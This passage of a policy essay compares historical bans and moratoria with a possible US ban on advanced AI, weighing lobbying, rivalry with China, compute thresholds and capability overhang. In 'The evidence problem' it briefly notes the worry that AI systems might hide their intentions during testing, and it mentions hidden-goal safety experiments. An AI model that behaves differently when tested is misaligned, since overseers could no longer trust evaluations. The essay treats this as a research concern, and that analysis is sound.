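In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, forming recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory and spread. In July 1974 eleven American scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

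The signatories wanted the halt to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. They also asked for an international meeting early the next year. Nobody could enforce the halt, so it would have ended as soon as laboratories stopped observing it. Many scientists disliked it, but they all complied, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004).

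In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists met as planned at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume work they had stopped six months before (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Most experiments could go ahead behind physical and biological barriers, while the riskiest would have to wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, replaced the Asilomar recommendations with its own guidelines. These were stricter, according to NIH (1976), and still ruled out some experiments.

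Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate recombinant DNA research between 1976 and 1979, and none became law. Donald Fredrickson, then director of NIH, preferred guidelines to legislation partly because he could revise them more easily. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that NIH relaxed its 1976 guidelines in January 1979, after experiments with the common gut bacterium *E. coli* had caused no harm. If Congress had written those guidelines into a statute, relaxing them might have required another act.

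The scientists who called the halt also stood to gain from ending it, since they wanted to do the experiments. Two of them, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had invented a method of cloning genes, and Stanford University applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the halt. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension in the field between safety concerns and commercial hopes, but in 1975 there was hardly any industry to fight over the outcome. Berg thought the process worked because scientists settled the matter before "an entrenched, intransigent and chronic opposition developed". He doubted it would work for later disputes involving economic self-interest or deep moral disagreement.

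Later halts concerned gain-of-function research, which makes a virus or bacterium more dangerous, for example by helping it spread between mammals. Scientists do it partly to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. In January 2012, researchers working on H5N1 bird flu announced a voluntary pause that was meant to last 60 days but lasted about a year.

In October 2014, following safety lapses at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, which officials hoped to do in less than a year but which took 38 months. The White House published guidance in January 2017, and the health department took another eleven months to turn it into a framework for reviewing individual projects. On 19 December 2017,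 the department issued the framework and NIH lifted the pause (*Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017).

Few people had a reason to press officials to end the gain-of-function funding pause quickly. *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (Shea, 2014) reports that the main funding institute had sent letters about the pause to at least 14 institutions, which held 18 grants or contracts between them. The institute had issued more than a thousand grants in the 2013 fiscal year alone. Agency heads could also exempt urgent work, and NIH director Francis Collins said that NIH had continued to fund some gain-of-function experiments during the moratorium (Scientific American, *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*). The affected laboratories had the most to gain from lifting it, and CIDRAP's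 *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that some planned to resume their experiments.

A second government halt began in May 2025. President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" one day before a stricter review policy from 2024 was due to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). His order gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without a new policy. The administration released it on 28 July 2026, nearly 15 months after the order.

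That policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), turns part of the suspension into a funding ban with no end date. Research that only might produce a more dangerous organism can receive money again after review by an independent body, but not until that body exists and each agency has issued its own guidance. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue that guidance. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says this second category remains paused in the meantime. Because no statute requires the policy, a later president could withdraw all of it, and it does not stop privately funded work. The policy acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would take an act of Congress.

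In both government halts, officials had to write rules before the work could resume, much like the condition for ending the pause in the Sanders and Casar AI bill. Both times, the officials took more than three times as long as planned. At Asilomar, the scientists who wanted to resume work designed the safeguards themselves, which may explain why they kept to their timetable.

### Moratoria on genetically modified crops

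The European Union and Switzerland both stopped the spread of genetically modified (GM) crops around the turn of the century. The EU did so without passing a law. A company that wanted to sell a new GM crop needed EU approval, and in June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food supply. Together they had enough votes to prevent a decision in favour. The European Commission could legally approve a product when governments were deadlocked, but chose not to. The halt would have continued until the Commission acted or the governments changed their minds.

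American, Canadian and Argentine farmers and their seed suppliers wanted access to the European market, and in May 2003 their governments complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU adopted the labelling and tracing rules later that year, and in May 2004 the Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for sale as food, which ended the halt after about five years. The WTO panel didn't rule until 2006, when it found that the EU had caused "undue delay" in handling applications but did not decide whether GM crops were safe.

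European farmers still grow very few GM crops. A 2015 EU law let each government ban their cultivation on its own territory, and more than half of the governments used it within months. The end of the halt mainly benefited exporters, because the EU has since approved dozens of GM crops for import as food and animal feed.

Switzerland's moratorium had a firmer legal basis and an end date. On 27 November 2005, about 56% of voters and every canton approved adding a five-year ban on growing GM plants to the federal constitution. Without further action, it would have expired on 27 November 2010.

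The Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009) proposed extending the moratorium on GM crops by three years, through ordinary law, so that a national research programme could finish. The programme reported in 2012 and found that GM crops posed no particular risk to the environment. Parliament extended the moratorium anyway, first to 2017 and then to 2021. The ETH Board's *Gene Technology Act* counted the next extension, to the end of 2025, as the fourth. By then Parliament was also asking the government how to authorise plants made with newer breeding techniques, such as gene editing.

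In 2024 a committee of the Swiss upper house favoured extending the country's GMO moratorium by only two years, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss GMO moratorium to be extended by two years* (2024). In June 2025 parliament extended it by five years, to the end of 2030. Swissinfo reported that the lower house voted for this by 153 to 42 because the government's planned law on new techniques would not be ready in time, and letting the moratorium expire would have left a legal gap.

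The reasons for extending the moratorium changed from unfinished research to an unfinished law, but political support stayed steady. In 2009 all the cantons and every farmers' organisation backed an extension, while scientists and some business groups opposed it. The government saw no urgent demand for GM crops from farmers or consumers. Opponents also had less to complain about because the ban was narrower than the word "moratorium" suggests. According to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, by the Swiss government's expert committee on biosafety (SECB), it does not cover field trials or the sale of GM food and feed, and Switzerland has authorised one GM soya and three kinds of GM maize.

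The Swiss sunset clause made Parliament revisit the question every few years. A legislature that has to vote by a deadline will often extend a ban if its replacement is not ready, and repeated delays can lead to repeated extensions.

### Yearly riders on American spending bills

A rider is a provision that members of Congress attach to a bill on another subject. Riders on the annual spending bills often forbid an agency to spend money on some activity, and they expire with the bill at the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. In principle they are the weakest bans Congress can pass, because their supporters have to get them passed again every year.

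The offshore drilling ban began as a spending rider. For the 1982 fiscal year, Congress barred the Interior Department from spending money to lease parts of the seabed off California to oil companies. Over the next decade, it extended the rider to most of the Atlantic and Pacific coasts, where tourism and the memory of a 1969 oil spill near Santa Barbara made drilling unpopular. President George H. W. Bush added a separate executive ban in 1990.

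In July 2008 oil passed $145 a barrel and petrol cost Americans more than $4 a gallon. President George W. Bush lifted the executive ban that month and urged Congress to let the rider expire. Most voters polled favoured more drilling, and many Republicans threatened to vote against any funding bill that renewed the ban. The Democrats who led both chambers wanted to avoid a government shutdown weeks before an election, so they left the rider out of their stopgap funding bill. The rider lapsed on 30 September after 27 years.

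By the end of that year oil cost less than $50 a barrel, but Congress did not restore the ban. Companies gained very little at first. In March 2010 the Obama administration proposed opening part of the Atlantic coast to drilling, but it dropped the plan after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico the following month. The government held no lease sale off the Atlantic or Pacific coast from the time the rider lapsed through the end of 2025.

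Two riders on human embryos have the same form as the drilling ban and are still in force. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment, which Congress first passed in January 1996, prohibits the health department from funding research that creates or destroys human embryos. The other, first enacted for the 2016 fiscal year, bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any application for a trial that would use an embryo with a heritable genetic modification. Nobody may legally run such a trial without the FDA's permission, so this rider amounts to a national ban, even for private clinics.

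Opponents of the Dickey-Wicker Amendment have been able to get much of what they wanted without repealing it. In 1999, the health department's lawyers decided that the rider did not cover stem cells that someone else had already taken from an embryo, and a federal appeals court accepted a similar reading in 2012. The rider also does not restrict private or state money, and California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004.

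There are fewer ways around the gene-editing rider, but fewer people oppose it. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, and scientists around the world condemned him. The following year a House subcommittee left the rider out of its draft spending bill, but the full committee put it back within weeks. Families at risk of passing on mitochondrial disease have the clearest reason to object, because the rider also blocks a treatment that replaces faulty mitochondria in an egg or embryo. British doctors reported in 2025 that eight babies had been born after this treatment. The American families who might use it are too few to have much influence over a spending bill.

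Stopgap bills make riders harder to drop than their one-year term suggests. When Congress fails to agree on new spending bills, it usually continues the old ones on the same terms, including their riders. A ban can therefore stay in force for another year unless Congress acts to remove it.

From the first renewal of each rider up to the 2026 fiscal year, Congress decided 67 times whether to keep one of these three bans, and dropped one once:

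lapse rate = 1 ÷ (27 + 30 + 10) ≈ 1.5% a year

At that rate, half of all such riders would still be in force after about 46 years. Many permanent laws are no more durable, but this figure almost certainly overstates how long riders last in general, because people rarely write about the ones Congress dropped after a year or two.

### Long bans with no end date

Prohibition was the hardest ban to repeal, because it was part of the Constitution. From January 1920, the Eighteenth Amendment banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard of Texas, who had helped write the amendment, said there was as much chance of repealing it as of a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail.

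The United States repealed Prohibition in 1933. Many Americans had already turned against it because of smuggling, gang violence and uneven enforcement. The Depression then gave them an economic argument. Federal income tax receipts fell by more than half between 1930 and 1933, and legal alcohol could bring in taxes and create jobs. Democrats campaigned on repeal in 1932 and won by a landslide. Congress sent a repeal amendment to the states in February 1933. It asked them to decide through specially elected conventions so that state legislators who feared the temperance movement could not hold the amendment up. The amendment received the last state approval it needed on 5 December.

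Brewers, distillers and the Treasury gained immediately from the repeal of Prohibition. Some breweries had stayed in business by making soft drinks and low-alcohol "near beer", so they could supply customers the day weak beer became legal in April 1933. States could keep their own bans after repeal, and Mississippi did so until 1966.

The U.S. ban on crude oil exports lasted much longer than Prohibition, although Congress could have repealed it by ordinary law. Arab oil producers had cut off supplies to the United States in 1973, and in December 1975 Congress told the president to restrict exports so that American oil would stay at home. Presidents could grant exceptions, and over the years they allowed some exports to Canada and from Alaska. The ban had no end date, but for decades that hardly mattered because the country imported far more oil than it could have exported.

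Fracking changed this after 2008 by opening up oil in shale rock. By 2015 American output had nearly doubled. Producers had to sell at home, at times for more than $20 a barrel below the world price, so they lobbied for repeal. Some refiners lobbied against it because they were buying the cheap oil. The House voted for repeal in October 2015, and President Obama threatened to veto the bill. Two months later he signed the repeal as part of a large spending act, in which Democrats won an extension of tax credits for wind and solar power. Exports rose from under half a million barrels a day in 2015 to about four million in 2023.

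The act that ended the export ban after 40 years also contained the first gene-editing rider. Congress paid little attention to the rider, which has now lasted a decade.

The rule against civil supersonic flight is older than the oil ban and still in force. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued it in 1973 to protect people on the ground from sonic booms, the loud cracks made by aircraft flying faster than sound. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the FAA's proposal to replace the rule, explains that the agency restricted speed rather than noise because researchers in 1973 could not say how strong a boom was acceptable, and nobody could reliably monitor or control booms. The agency noted even then that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground.

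The FAA could lift its supersonic ban without Congress, so in principle this was the easiest of the three long bans to reverse. But almost no one had a reason to ask for that. Concorde, the only supersonic airliner to stay in service for long, flew mainly over the ocean and retired in 2003. In 1990 the FAA proposed airport noise limits for supersonic aircraft, but it withdrew them in 1994, saying it needed more research.

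That changed when American start-ups began designing new supersonic jets. In February 2025, a test aircraft built by Boom Supersonic flew faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground, using a technique called Mach cutoff. At the right height and speed, and in the right weather, the atmosphere bends the shock waves upwards before they reach the surface. Four months later, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban, which was likely to help companies such as Boom, according to FLYING's *Trump Orders End to Ban on Overland Supersonic Flight*.

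The order set a deadline of 3 December 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), but the FAA did not publish its proposal until 2 July 2026. The proposal would allow supersonic flight over land if the boom at the surface stays below 0.11 pounds per square foot. The National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) expected opposition from environmental and anti-noise groups. In late August, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the rulemaking as pending and the ban as still in force. According to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026), the FAA must also set take-off and landing noise standards before airlines can use the new jets, and it hopes to finish both sets of rules by mid-2027. Free Times adds that the House passed a bill in March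 2026 that would require the agency to allow boomless flights. The Senate has until this Congress ends in January 2027 to pass it.

### What the bans that ended had in common

| Ban and years | Legal form | If nobody acted | Who gained, or would gain, from lifting it | What ended it, or where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975, guidelines 1976 | Voluntary halt | Continued only while scientists observed it | The scientists themselves, later biotechnology firms | Agreement at Asilomar, then NIH guidelines |
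| Gain-of-function research, 2014–2017 | Pause in federal funding | Continued | A few laboratories | A new review framework |
| Gain-of-function research, since 2025 | Executive order, then federal policy | Continues | A few laboratories | Partly permanent; the rest awaits agency guidance |
| GM crops in the EU, 1999–2004 | Governments blocking approvals | Continued | Seed companies, exporting countries | New labelling rules, with a WTO case pending |
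| GM crops in Switzerland, since 2005 | Constitutional ban, then statute, always with an end date | Lapses | Seed companies, some researchers | Extended five times, now to the end of 2030 |
| Offshore drilling, 1981–2008 | Yearly rider | Lapsed | Oil companies, motorists if prices fell | Record oil prices before an election |
| Embryo research, since 1996 | Yearly rider | Lapses | Researchers, some patients | Renewed every year |
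| Embryo gene editing, since the 2016 fiscal year | Yearly rider | Lapses | A few researchers and families | Renewed every year |
| Alcohol, 1920–1933 | Constitutional amendment | Continued | Brewers, distillers, the Treasury, drinkers | The Depression and the 1932 election |
| Crude oil exports, 1975–2015 | Statute | Continued | Oil producers | The shale boom and a budget deal |
| Overland supersonic flight, since 1973 | Agency rule | Continues | Makers of supersonic jets | Repeal ordered in 2025 and proposed in 2026 |

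Four of these bans would have expired without further action, and legislators have let only one expire. Three of the bans with no end date fell or started to fall once an industry had a strong reason to oppose them. The legal difficulty of ending a ban explains less about how long it lasts than we might expect. Prohibition lasted 14 years even though ending it took a constitutional amendment, while the supersonic rule has lasted 53 years even though an agency decision alone could end it.

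The alcohol, drilling and oil export bans each had opponents for years, and fell when a depression, a price spike or a production boom sharply raised the ban's cost to many people or to a rich industry. The embryo riders and the Swiss moratorium have never cost that much, partly because the riders still allow private research and the moratorium still allows imported food. State bans on nuclear power also became easier to repeal when electricity was scarce.

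The research halts and the EU's block on GM crops ended differently, with regulation replacing them and some restrictions continuing afterwards. Opponents only had to agree on rules with the halts' supporters, not defeat them. This process can still be slow, as it was for the gain-of-function pauses, if the people writing the rules lose little by being late.

Evidence about the original danger mattered in some cases. NIH relaxed its DNA guidelines because experiments had proved safe, and the FAA could propose a noise limit because engineers had learned to keep sonic booms from reaching the ground. But the Swiss moratorium continued after the research programme that was meant to inform it had finished, and the drilling ban ended without any finding that oil spills had become less likely.

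Eleven cases are too few to test any of this properly, and they are not a random sample, since they are well-known bans, mostly American, and exclude moratoria that expired quietly after a year. It is also easy to identify who stood to gain from lifting a ban once we know it was lifted. A different list might support the opposite conclusion. Leaded petrol and CFCs (the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer) both had large industries behind them, and the bans on them have lasted because companies found substitutes they could sell.

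## Would a ban on AI be harder or easier to lift than past bans?

Congress would probably come under more pressure to repeal or weaken a ban on advanced AI than it did with most past bans, because rich companies would oppose it from the first day and China might keep building. But the ban would be harder to lift for a good reason, because it would prohibit some of the experiments that could show whether the danger had passed. A pause with a fixed compute threshold could also remain law for years after developers learned to build the same systems with less computing power.

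### Barnett's case that a pause would last

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in a 2023 essay that a pause on AI could easily become indefinite. He writes that some moratoria on technologies ended quickly, such as the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA experiments, the 2014 pause in gain-of-function funding and the Food and Drug Administration's partial moratorium on genetic screening in 2013. Others became indefinite bans, such as the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which led to a treaty in 1963, and the bans in many countries on cloning humans or editing the genes of embryos.

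Barnett put the chance of an indefinite AI pause at 10% to 50%. He told a commenter that he thought such a pause was somewhat plausible and was not claiming it was very likely. He means legal restrictions, with no fixed, predictable end date, that hold back the spread of advanced AI for over ten years longer than if governments had left it alone. By advanced AI he means systems that can cheaply automate nearly all human intellectual work. The estimate covers every route to such restrictions, including an outright ban and regulation so strict that it amounts to one. It does not measure how often a short pause would become a long one.

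He gives several reasons why governments might keep extending a pause:

- Nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe, so a law that demanded proof might hold for decades.
- Chips and algorithms would improve during the pause, so ending it could cause a sudden jump in capability, and governments might be afraid to risk that.
- People with other motives, such as fear of losing their jobs, could take over the campaign to keep the pause.

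Barnett's example of an extended pause is Germany, which shut its oldest reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and then decided to close all its reactors. The example is weaker than it looks because Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power and had only recently postponed the closures.

His two classes also leave out much of the historical record. Switzerland keeps extending its moratorium on genetically modified crops by a few years at a time, while six American states' bans on nuclear power and the federal ban on crude oil exports lasted decades before ending. The status of his own examples has changed too. Gain-of-function research has been under a new funding halt since 2025. The nuclear test moratorium collapsed in 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the 1963 treaty that followed still allowed underground tests. Barnett is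 right that moratoria often outlast their planned length, but many eventually end.

### Two kinds of reply

Barnett also argued that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would probably require a world government with intrusive surveillance, because any country that broke away could become immensely rich. In the comments on his essay, Zach Stein-Perlman replied that people and states would almost certainly prefer to give up the pause. Chris Leong thought a short pause was unlikely to become indefinite, because AI capabilities would spread to the countries with the laxest rules and other governments would feel they had to compete. David Manheim objected that Barnett had misdescribed the proposal. In Manheim's version, research would continue during the pause, and governments would allow particular kinds of AI as experts found them safe.

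Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts gave a different reply in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023). He thinks ordinary regulation could hold AI back for decades without a police state. American nuclear construction stalled for decades after 1978 because regulation made new plants uneconomic, while the rest of the economy kept growing. He adds that when regulation crushes a centre of innovation, the industry often fails to re-form elsewhere, and that only a few companies in the world can make the most advanced chips. Most of his historical evidence covers pauses of about 50 years, and he admits that he has much less for a pause of 1,000 years.

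The two replies are hard to use together. If Stein-Perlman and Leong are right, a pause would end before it did much harm, but it might also end before it did much good. If Heninger is right, a ban could last half a century without extraordinary effort, which is what someone worried about a mistaken ban would fear.

### Public opinion, regulators and a smaller industry

American voters were hostile to data centers in November 2026. "Big majorities" opposed building one in their own community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Of 41 local measures on restricting data centers in ten states, the industry's side won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations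 ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centers also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control.

It is less clear how much voters care about AI itself. An NBC exit poll found that 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. Both figures could be right, since a voter can call AI a major factor and still name the cost of living as the main one. When Buchanan's respondents chose industries for Democrats to crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

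This kind of opinion would protect a ban better against repeal than against amendment. A senator who proposed to repeal a ban on superintelligence would be siding with an unpopular industry and would gain few votes. But if most voters aren't following the subject closely, they are unlikely to notice an amendment that changes a definition or raises a threshold. Voters could be paying more attention by 2028, since possible presidential candidates are already publishing AI plans, as the Los Angeles Times reports.

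The hostility could also fade if its causes did. Companies could address complaints about electricity bills and noise by paying for their own power or building further from houses. Other complaints will be harder to settle. At the panel Mills covered, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters felt that the world was moving faster and that they had less control over it, rather than being angry about any one thing AI had done.

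Voters would have less reason to turn against a narrow ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book calling for a halt to superintelligence, argue in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, that most people would hardly notice one. They say ChatGPT would remain available but change less often, and medical AI could be exempt if it had proper oversight. The Swiss moratorium on genetically modified crops has probably lasted partly because it is similarly narrow.

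The Department of Artificial Intelligence in the September bill could also help keep restrictions in place, because officials can expect blame if they approve a system that later causes a disaster, but hardly anyone notices if they reject one that would have been safe. Yudkowsky and Soares think that regulators are often far too cautious, and that the FDA kills many more people by delaying good drugs than it saves by blocking dangerous ones. They still support banning superintelligence because they expect it to kill everyone.

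However, the department's main interest would be in regulating AI, which it could do without a pause. Once the pause ended, it would review every company's application for a charter, which would give it more work and probably a larger budget. Its staff would have good reason to resist a law that abolished the department, but less reason to prolong the pause.

Nuclear phase-outs became harder to reverse once the plants had closed and their workers had left. This effect would be weaker for an AI pause, at least for some years, because companies could keep selling the systems they had already released. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would also still earn money from advertising, shopping and cloud computing, so they could keep paying lobbyists to get the pause lifted. Firms that exist only to build more advanced systems would be more likely to shrink, and their researchers might move abroad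 or into other fields.

### The evidence problem

To lift a ban because the danger has passed, legislators need evidence that it has. The most direct way to find out whether people can control a superintelligent system is to build one, which the ban would forbid. A failed test might also be impossible to undo. Regulators of recombinant DNA and supersonic flight could rely on much cheaper and less dangerous tests.

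AI systems might also behave differently during tests. Barnett pointed out that many safety researchers worry about a system that hides its intentions even under close examination. Unless researchers get much better at working out what a system is doing internally, good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards. He therefore doubted that companies could prove their systems safe within six months, or perhaps even within decades.

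How much this matters depends on the condition for ending the ban. The campaign group PauseAI wants development to resume only when it becomes possible to build "provably safe AI", according to its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*. The Statement on Superintelligence asks for broad scientific consensus, which would also be hard to reach without experiments. The pause in the September bill avoids the problem because it ends when a department has staff and rules, even if no one has learned more about safety.

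Supporters of a pause reply that a lot of research could continue. Scientists could study how smaller models work, test ways of supervising them and examine the large systems that companies had already released. PauseAI would also let regulators approve particular training runs above the threshold, so researchers could learn from bigger systems when they had good reason to think them safe. Manheim compares this to banning nuclear weapons tests while allowing laboratory work that helps engineers build better power plants.

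This is a good reply to a total ban on research, but the details of the law matter. The September bill's rule against modifying or fine-tuning covered systems would stop some common safety experiments, such as training a model to pursue a hidden goal and then checking whether other researchers can discover it. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so a 10^25 threshold would rule out such experiments on most of the systems people now worry about.

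Results from small models also may not carry over to large ones. Researchers can't learn much about a system capable of deceiving its testers from one too weak to do so. Research below the threshold would probably narrow the disagreement among experts without settling it, so a Congress that wanted certainty would still not have it.

If the United States paused alone, foreign laboratories could supply some of the missing evidence. If a Chinese company built a far more capable system and nothing went wrong, the ban would be much harder to defend. If something did go wrong, the ban would become very popular but might no longer help.

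### Money, rivalry and the military

Many past bans went unchallenged for decades because no rich industry had much to gain from ending them, but AI developers would have a strong reason to seek repeal as soon as a ban took effect.

Political groups that favoured faster AI development spent heavily in the 2026 elections but "struggled to turn spending into victories", according to Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. They may do better lobbying Congress, where they can ask for technical changes that few voters will hear about. They would also have some allies who attract public sympathy. When Representative Ansari called for a pause, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI research might save his life, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

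Congress might also be more willing to end a ban if other rules were already in place, as happened when a review framework replaced the gain-of-function pause in 2017. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several candidates, including the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in June. It would require independent audits and incident reports, and let the secretary of commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Members uneasy about repealing a ban could point to such a law as its replacement.

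Rivalry with China would put pressure on an AI ban in a way that it didn't for California's halt on building nuclear reactors, when no foreign rival gained much. The Trump administration sees AI development as a race, and critics of strict rules say the United States would lose its lead under them. Each new Chinese model would give opponents of a ban another argument for repeal, whether or not the model was dangerous.

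PauseAI accepts that one country's pause might fail for this reason, and proposes a treaty with sanctions for countries that break it. The United States and its allies control much of the supply of advanced chips, so they could slow a country that refused to join. Crowell & Moring expects that Congress may restrict chip exports before the end of this session. Such limits would make a domestic ban easier to sustain by keeping rivals further behind, but they would give China more reason to make its own chips, and the effect might wear off within a few years.

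Military demand would probably lead to exemptions before repeal. The nuclear powers that signed the 1963 test ban treaty went on to carry out more than a thousand tests underground, which the treaty allowed, so they kept developing weapons without leaving it. Armed forces have a clear use for AI that can find targets, break into computer networks or plan operations. If Congress exempted them, the ban would still apply to companies while the government built the systems the ban was meant to prevent, probably in secret. A military that suspected its rivals of cheating would push harder for an exemption, and the suspicion could be justified, since the Soviet Union kept a large biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons.

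### How a fixed threshold stops working

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of capability with fewer training operations. If the amount needed falls by a factor of g every year, then after t years a developer needs

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

If the number of operations needed to train a given system falls threefold each year, it will be 1/243 of the original number after five years (3^5 = 243). A developer who stayed just under a fixed threshold of 10^25 operations could then train a system that would take about 2.4 × 10^27 operations today. The pause would still be law, but it would no longer prevent developers from training the systems Congress had meant to block.

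Estimates of g vary a lot. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, compared more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: five to fourteen months), or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about fourfold a year.

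| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the figure comes from | Share still needed after 5 years | What a 10^25 run in year 5 would take today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | Slow end of Ho and colleagues' range | About 1/20 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 3-fold | Close to their central estimate | 1/243 | 2.4 × 10^27 |
| 4-fold | Amodei's guess | 1/1,024 | 10^28 |
| 5.3-fold | Fast end of Ho and colleagues' range | About 1/4,100 | 4 × 10^28 |

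Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, 50 times the threshold in the September bill. If the compute needed to match a given system falls threefold each year, a company could legally train an equally capable one after about three and a half years. The wait would be between six and seven years at the slow end of the range and less than two and a half at the fast end.

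The ban itself would probably slow this progress. Heninger expects money and talent to leave the field during a long pause. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found that most of the measured gains in efficiency came from methods that help much more at large scale, and that small models had improved far more slowly than earlier estimates implied. If developers could train only below 10^25 operations, they would miss some of the gains that appear above that level and find it harder to discover new ones. The figures in the table are therefore better read as what would happen if research carried on as before.

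The secretary in the September bill could respond by lowering the threshold every year. To keep up with a threefold annual fall, the threshold would have to be about 4 × 10^22 operations after five years. A run of 10^25 operations takes roughly 10,000 modern chips for a month, which is hard to hide, but a run of 4 × 10^22 takes about 41, which a university department or a small company might own. Each cut would also bring more organisations under the pause and give them a reason to oppose it.

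A law can also use tests other than compute. PauseAI would cover models with more than 10^12 parameters and models likely to be more capable than GPT-4, although it concedes that developers find it hard to predict what a model can do before they train it. The permanent part of the September bill doesn't depend on compute, so better algorithms would not create a loophole in it. But inspectors would have to test finished systems to enforce it, so they could identify a forbidden system only after somebody had built it.

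### What could happen when a ban is lifted

Chips would keep improving during a ban unless the ban covered them too. The AI researcher Nora Belrose, quoted by PauseAI, notes that the performance of graphics chips for a given price doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, developers could buy 16 times as much computing power for their money after ten years, and 256 times as much after twenty. If a government lifted the ban all at once, they could immediately use all of this stored-up potential, which researchers call an overhang. Belrose fears that AI capabilities would then rise too fast for people to respond in time.

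A rough calculation shows how big the jump might be. Suppose that developers can afford runs of 5 × 10^26 operations today and that a pause holds them to 10^25 for five years. Chips become four times as cost-effective in that time, so the same budget would buy 2 × 10^27 operations:

jump = largest affordable run ÷ largest permitted run = 2 × 10^27 ÷ 10^25 = 200

The first big training run after the pause could therefore use 200 times as many operations as the last legal one. Better algorithms don't add to this figure, because developers could already use them below the threshold. Since some progress would continue during the pause, the jump at its end would be smaller than under a ban that also stopped progress below the threshold.

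Without a pause, developers would have reached the same level, probably sooner, so the worry is how quickly capability rises. If it rises over several years, researchers can study each generation of systems, fix problems and warn governments before the next one arrives. If it rises within a few months, they would have to rely on safety methods tested only on much weaker systems.

There are several reasons to doubt the jump would be so large. Chipmakers fund their research from sales, and a pause would make them lose some of their biggest orders. Companies would need time to rebuild their teams and assemble enough chips in one place. They also tend to increase the size of training runs in stages, because a failed run at 200 times the previous scale would waste a great deal of money. PauseAI says there are strong arguments that an overhang is unlikely, and it would also pause relevant improvements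 in chips, although far more companies would oppose a law against better chips. Nobody has stopped and restarted AI development on this scale, so both sides are mostly reasoning from theory.

Fear of a jump could itself keep a ban in place, because legislators would hesitate to lift it and chips would improve further while they waited. They could avoid this by raising the threshold in steps. Doubling it every six months, for example, would spread a 200-fold increase over nearly four years.

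## What is gained by a ban that is hard to lift?

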